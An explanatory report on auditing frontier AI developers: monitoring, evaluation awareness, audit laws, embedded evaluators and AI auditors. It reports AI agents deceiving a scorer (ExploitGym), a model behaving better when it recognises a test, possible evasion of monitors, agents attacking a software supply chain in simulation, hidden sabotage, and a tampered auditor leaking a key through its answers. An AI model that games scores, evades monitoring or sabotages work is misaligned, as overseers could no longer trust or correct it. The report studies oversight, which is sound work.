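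OpenAI attributes little or none of the change to recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model do more of its computation internally before it writes anything, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, questions this. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has warned that extending such techniques could destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. If he is right, a developer's design choice could deprive inspectors of one of their main tools, much as Iran did when it removed the IAEA's cameras.

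Legible reasoning would not solve every problem. A commenter on LessWrong described an employee who handles alerts, many of them false, from hundreds or thousands of agents and sees only AI-written summaries of their actions. As agents work together more, there may be no single transcript that shows something is wrong. Another commenter replied that most transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were damning on their own, and that a monitor told to look for serious misconduct should have caught them easily. Both agreed that good monitoring would probably have caught this incident, but they disagreed about whether it would catch a less obvious one.

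### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested and behaves well as a result can also mislead a monitor. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. METR had also seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

The error in the test results depends on how much Astra changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, which the figure of 41.1% does not measure. If its behaviour stays the same, recognition causes no error. If instead it misbehaves in 2% of samples when it does not recognise a test and never when it does, an evaluator would measure a rate of about 1.2%, a little over half the rate expected in ordinary use. The error would be larger if Astra also recognised some tests without showing it, which is more likely in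 a model whose written reasoning has become less informative.

An inspector could ignore every sample in which the model showed awareness of being tested. A clean result from 1,000 samples would then count as a clean result from 589, and the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%. That increase is small, but the remaining samples may not be typical, because the scenarios a model treats as real may also be the ones least likely to elicit misbehaviour.

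Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The agents in ExploitGym knew that something would score their work, so they put great effort into deceiving the scorer. AISI cannot say whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were characters in an exercise. If it did, it might be more careful with people it believed to be real. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary only how much a test looks like a test and compare the results.

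### Automated audits in system cards

Developers publish much of this evidence in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks when it is released. Part of their content now comes from automated auditing, as it did for Claude 4. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it uses AI to monitor every external use in which the model works with tools, through a system similar to its internal one. OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

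Outside organisations check some of these claims by retesting the model, and their results can give a different impression. OpenAI reports that, across its alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that AISI found Astra could attack the software supply chain in simulated environments, where it wrote malicious code, created fake identities and pushed malware into repositories. Both findings could be true, since OpenAI compared two models over many tests and AISI's finding concerns a single kind of attack. A reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would learn little about the risk in AISI's scenario.

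Retesting the model does not show how much the developer's monitors miss. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made its monitor more sensitive to the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. That is sensible, but a monitor tuned this way may be much better at detecting those behaviours than new ones. An outside auditor could measure the difference by planting kinds of misconduct that the developer had not prepared the monitor for.

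In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's open cheating and concealment, because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch something worse, but added that it might worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, OpenAI described Astra as both better behaved and harder to monitor. An outsider cannot tell from the published results alone whether Astra misbehaves less or is caught less often.

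METR considers that question impossible to settle with a traditional pre-release test, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Assessors embedded in the company might get that access. METR has also called on developers to log every incident of this kind and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Unlike the August inquiry, such an investigation would examine how training and deployment had produced the behaviour.

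## What laws, standards and company commitments ask of auditors

The METR and Redwood investigators could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited them. SB 53, California's main law on the most capable AI models, did not even require OpenAI to report the attack. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that developers must report only "critical safety incidents". The law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

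Newer rules and proposals in Europe and the United States would give auditors more access and independence. They offer less help to auditors who have both but still cannot tell sound work from faulty work.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest right of access. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to show that the model complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses, with a maximum of 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such access would have helped the METR and Redwood investigators, who could not question the main model involved in the attack, though it would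 not have shown them which of the agents' actions were deceptive.

Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception makes sense given the shortage of experts, but it makes the commitment weakest for the models that are hardest to judge. For high-risk uses of AI, the Act will also require that the people overseeing a system can understand it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

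Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law will have to register from January 2029. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited organisation within the past year. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, though having one may reduce their liability for harm.

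An auditor can check internal controls without judging any output. For example, it can confirm that a company has a rule for halting dangerous projects, and that managers applied it, without understanding the projects. The conclusion is then about as narrow as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to Mondaq, an auditor must supply its certifications and a standard operating procedure, among other things, to register, but the list includes no test of whether the auditor can find a fault.

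Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up their work. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that criteria for the verification organisations are now due by May 2027. He also convened a panel of four experts, whose recommendations he released on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals:

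- The state would license auditors, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical expertise.
- State officials might assign auditors to developers, instead of letting developers hire them.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of 15 days.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them before 7 December. Assigning auditors, as in the Gujarat trial, would remove one reason for them to be lenient. Disclosing computing power would let inspectors compare it with the number of experiments a developer reports. Revoking licences for lack of expertise would be harder because the state would first need a way to measure expertise, such as a test on planted faults.

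Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A laboratory that completes 10,000 pieces of research a quarter would produce 40,000 between audits.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public.

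### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor who relies on a company's own account should say so, because readers may otherwise give the conclusion too much weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such reliance clear.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies; the conclusion mostly concerns one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
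| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more internal records and interviews staff over several months | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about an important matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and early pilots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the technical gap is. It examines treaties between rival states, which need a similar level of proof. An inspector would have to confirm that models and test results came from the process the developer declared, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres.

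Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could help: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The sensors could show whether a data centre did more work than its owner declared. But many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attacks, and a determined cheat could probably get around them for now. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

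Assurance levels mainly address the risk that an auditee misleads the auditor. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could miss a fault that the developer also missed. The auditors in the Redwood experiment missed most of the planted faults even though they had the code, results and logs, and more access to the company would not have helped them recognize the faults.

Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors with deep expertise, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. That body would be well placed to measure auditors' sensitivity and false-positive rates. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, because a model update can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit like the one Illinois requires would need continuous monitoring as well to meet that standard.

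### What access, data and computing power can buy

Developers resist giving auditors access to their models' internals, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors lose without this access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's access to the target model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size.

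How much access helped depended on the task. The first task was to estimate the average difference in how a model treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries it made. The probe did better when given the model's raw score and its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. The layer nearest the input was one of the most useful, probably because it retained traces of the input the developer had actually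 used. Both tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a large language model.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply, with or without its word probabilities | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
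| The above and the last hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer helped as much as having slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts, and seeing further layers added almost nothing. A developer and an auditor could use such results to negotiate access. The auditor might accept a single layer instead of the whole model, or ask for far more transcripts if the developer refused to show any internals.

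These probes learned from transcripts that researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest, but an inspector of advanced AI is likely to lack such labels. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most training data. On one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. An auditor looking for a form of deception that nobody has labelled should therefore not expect the accuracy a developer reports for familiar forms.

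### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

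Working inside the company could help an evaluator who cannot judge a system alone, because the people who built it often know its weaknesses. But some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the weaknesses of MCAS and apparently did not tell the FAA. An embedded evaluator also needs the freedom and a good reason to report what they learn.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the matter urgent, but thinks governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay.

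On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems not to meet the second condition, because nine months earlier Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An unfavourable report could therefore put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Anthropic says the deal is not exclusive and that it will add other evaluators, which would make one lenient report easier to spot.

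METR, with which Anthropic is also in talks, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for future access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Pooled funding would not remove this pressure unless someone other than the developer also controlled access.

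OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations will receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

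Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. One claim it will examine is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. This claim concerns how sensitive OpenAI's monitors are, which matters more to an outsider than another clean test result. But six people working full-time for four months have only about 4,000 hours, enough to examine about 90 pieces of work in depth at the 45 hours that Bodkin and colleagues budget for each comprehension audit.

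OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This restriction is most serious for an evaluator who can't judge the work directly and relies on employees to explain it.

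### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The three say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In a public letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep working with outsiders and warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking.

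OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the letter mentioned, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to outside assessors.

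Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, though they had not seen OpenAI's evidence. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but the November agreement suggests that it has not. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. A written rule could help by letting staff answer an embedded evaluator's questions without first asking a manager. California's panel also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

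### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

A government that cannot hire enough experts could license private ones. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed this in 2023 and have since updated the idea. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar plan. In outline, the government would decide what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and licensed verifiers would check whether developers achieve them. A verifier whose clients fall short could lose its licence. In Fathom's version, developers can opt in and receive some protection from liability in return. Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits and sat on California's panel.

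Supporters expect verifiers to compete by inventing better tests. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, also argues that separating the technical work from political choices would "insulate the facts". In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl thinks that verifiers would compete to be fast, cheap and undemanding. He compares them with the agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and could take a package to a more compliant agency if one refused it the top grade. The agencies had government approval too, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

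The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell which verifiers are bad. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 1% chance of a serious incident every year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 5% chance. If each verifier has three clients, there is a 46% chance that none of the lenient verifier's clients has an incident in five years, and a 14% chance that at least one of the strict verifier's clients does, so the government might revoke the wrong licence. A reader who commented on Scholl's article added that the rating agencies could at least read every loan, whereas an AI auditor can inspect only part of a model.

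Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. A regulator might preserve some of that competition by giving more work to the verifiers that are best at finding faults planted to test them. The regulator could then compare verifiers without waiting for a disaster.

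The state could also do the hardest audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, while private firms under public oversight handle most governance and security audits. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The paper describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't assess how well it works. It classes aviation as having heavy public involvement in every step, although the FAA delegated most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

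### Testing the staff instead of the work

Comprehension audits avoid part of the difficulty by examining people. An auditor who cannot tell whether an AI-made experiment is sound can still ask whether the people who approved it understand it. Bodkin and colleagues worry that they may not, citing randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and did not work significantly faster on average.

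The auditor first chooses a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a new dataset, a change to how a model learns, or an experiment and its conclusion. A contribution may involve hundreds of agents, but whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it. Auditors can choose contributions because they are important, because nobody seems to have reviewed them, or at random. They study the code, results and history without telling the team. Unless they chose the contribution at random, they may then decide that an audit is unnecessary and explain why in writing.

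Next the auditors call the team to a meeting, which might last ninety minutes, with too little notice for the team to cram. Bodkin and colleagues compare it to the oral defence of a thesis. In the laboratory, an auditor might ask why the agents chose a particular dataset, how many runs they made before the one they reported, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Team members can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. If they learned something only after approving the work, they have to say so.

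At least one person must thoroughly understand each part of the design, the software and the research process. The team needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team understands every aspect examined well enough | At most, optional recommendations |
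| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important part | The team must close it by a deadline |
| Failure | There is a significant gap in an important part | The company pauses releases and internal uses that depend on the work until the team closes the gap |
| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a failure, because employees who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

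Bodkin and colleagues expect the threat of a pause to give a company a reason to slow down when its staff lose track of what the agents are doing. They also expect people to check AI-made work more carefully if they may have to explain it, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable did so. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit in a frontier laboratory, so both effects are predictions.

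A team can understand its work well and still overlook a fault. If better understanding doubled the share of faults reviewers catch from 17% to 34%, they would still miss 66%, and the team could honestly pass its audit. The audit would be especially weak against an agent that hid a few lines of sabotage in a design the team understood. Because different people may answer for different parts, a team could also pass without anyone noticing that two sound components fail when combined.

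Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that secret projects could escape the audits, although large ones would be hard to hide because they need so much computing power. The audits also require auditors with a subject expert's knowledge, who can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely fluent. This is easier than finding every fault in the work, but may still be too hard for a regulator's inspectors.

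### An auditor that forgets

Anyone who knows enough to conduct such an audit could also take valuable secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict agreements. Technology can also protect the auditor's secrets from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on one such arrangement, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from training a model on them.

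A more ambitious proposal is to use an AI auditor and erase its memory afterwards. The inspector and the developer would agree on a model and load it onto a sealed computer at the developer's site. The auditor could read everything there, including code and training data that the developer would never show a person. It would send out a short report in an agreed format, and then the two sides would wipe the computer. A human auditor's memory cannot be erased this way. The AI auditor could also read far more than a person, so the method would address the volume of material as well as secrecy.

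Both sides would have to trust the computer. The developer would want proof that the auditor kept no copy, and the inspector would want proof that the developer had not replaced or manipulated the auditor. The secure chips that Baker and colleagues describe might eventually provide some of this proof. Even a very short report could leak something. If someone had tampered with the auditor, its answers to 200 yes-or-no questions could encode a 128-bit encryption key.

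A stricter limit on the report protects more secrets but leaves the inspector with less to check. When faults are rare, most of the pieces an automated auditor flags may be sound, so the inspector would normally examine them to find the real faults. The inspector cannot do this if the evidence is secret and the auditor no longer has it. A few people with permission to see the material would then have to check the flagged pieces on site.

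Erasure also conflicts with the need to keep evidence. Auditors registered under AB 1405 must keep supporting documents for ten years, and a developer that appealed against a finding would want to see the reasons for it. As a compromise, the developer could keep an encrypted record of the audit, and the inspector could keep the record's cryptographic fingerprint. In a dispute, a court or review board could open the record and check it against the fingerprint.

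Before the inspection, the inspector could test how often the auditor catches faults planted in records that contain no secrets. Choosing which model to use as the auditor would be harder, since a copy of the developer's own model might share its blind spots, while a competitor's model would bring a second company's secrets into the inspection.
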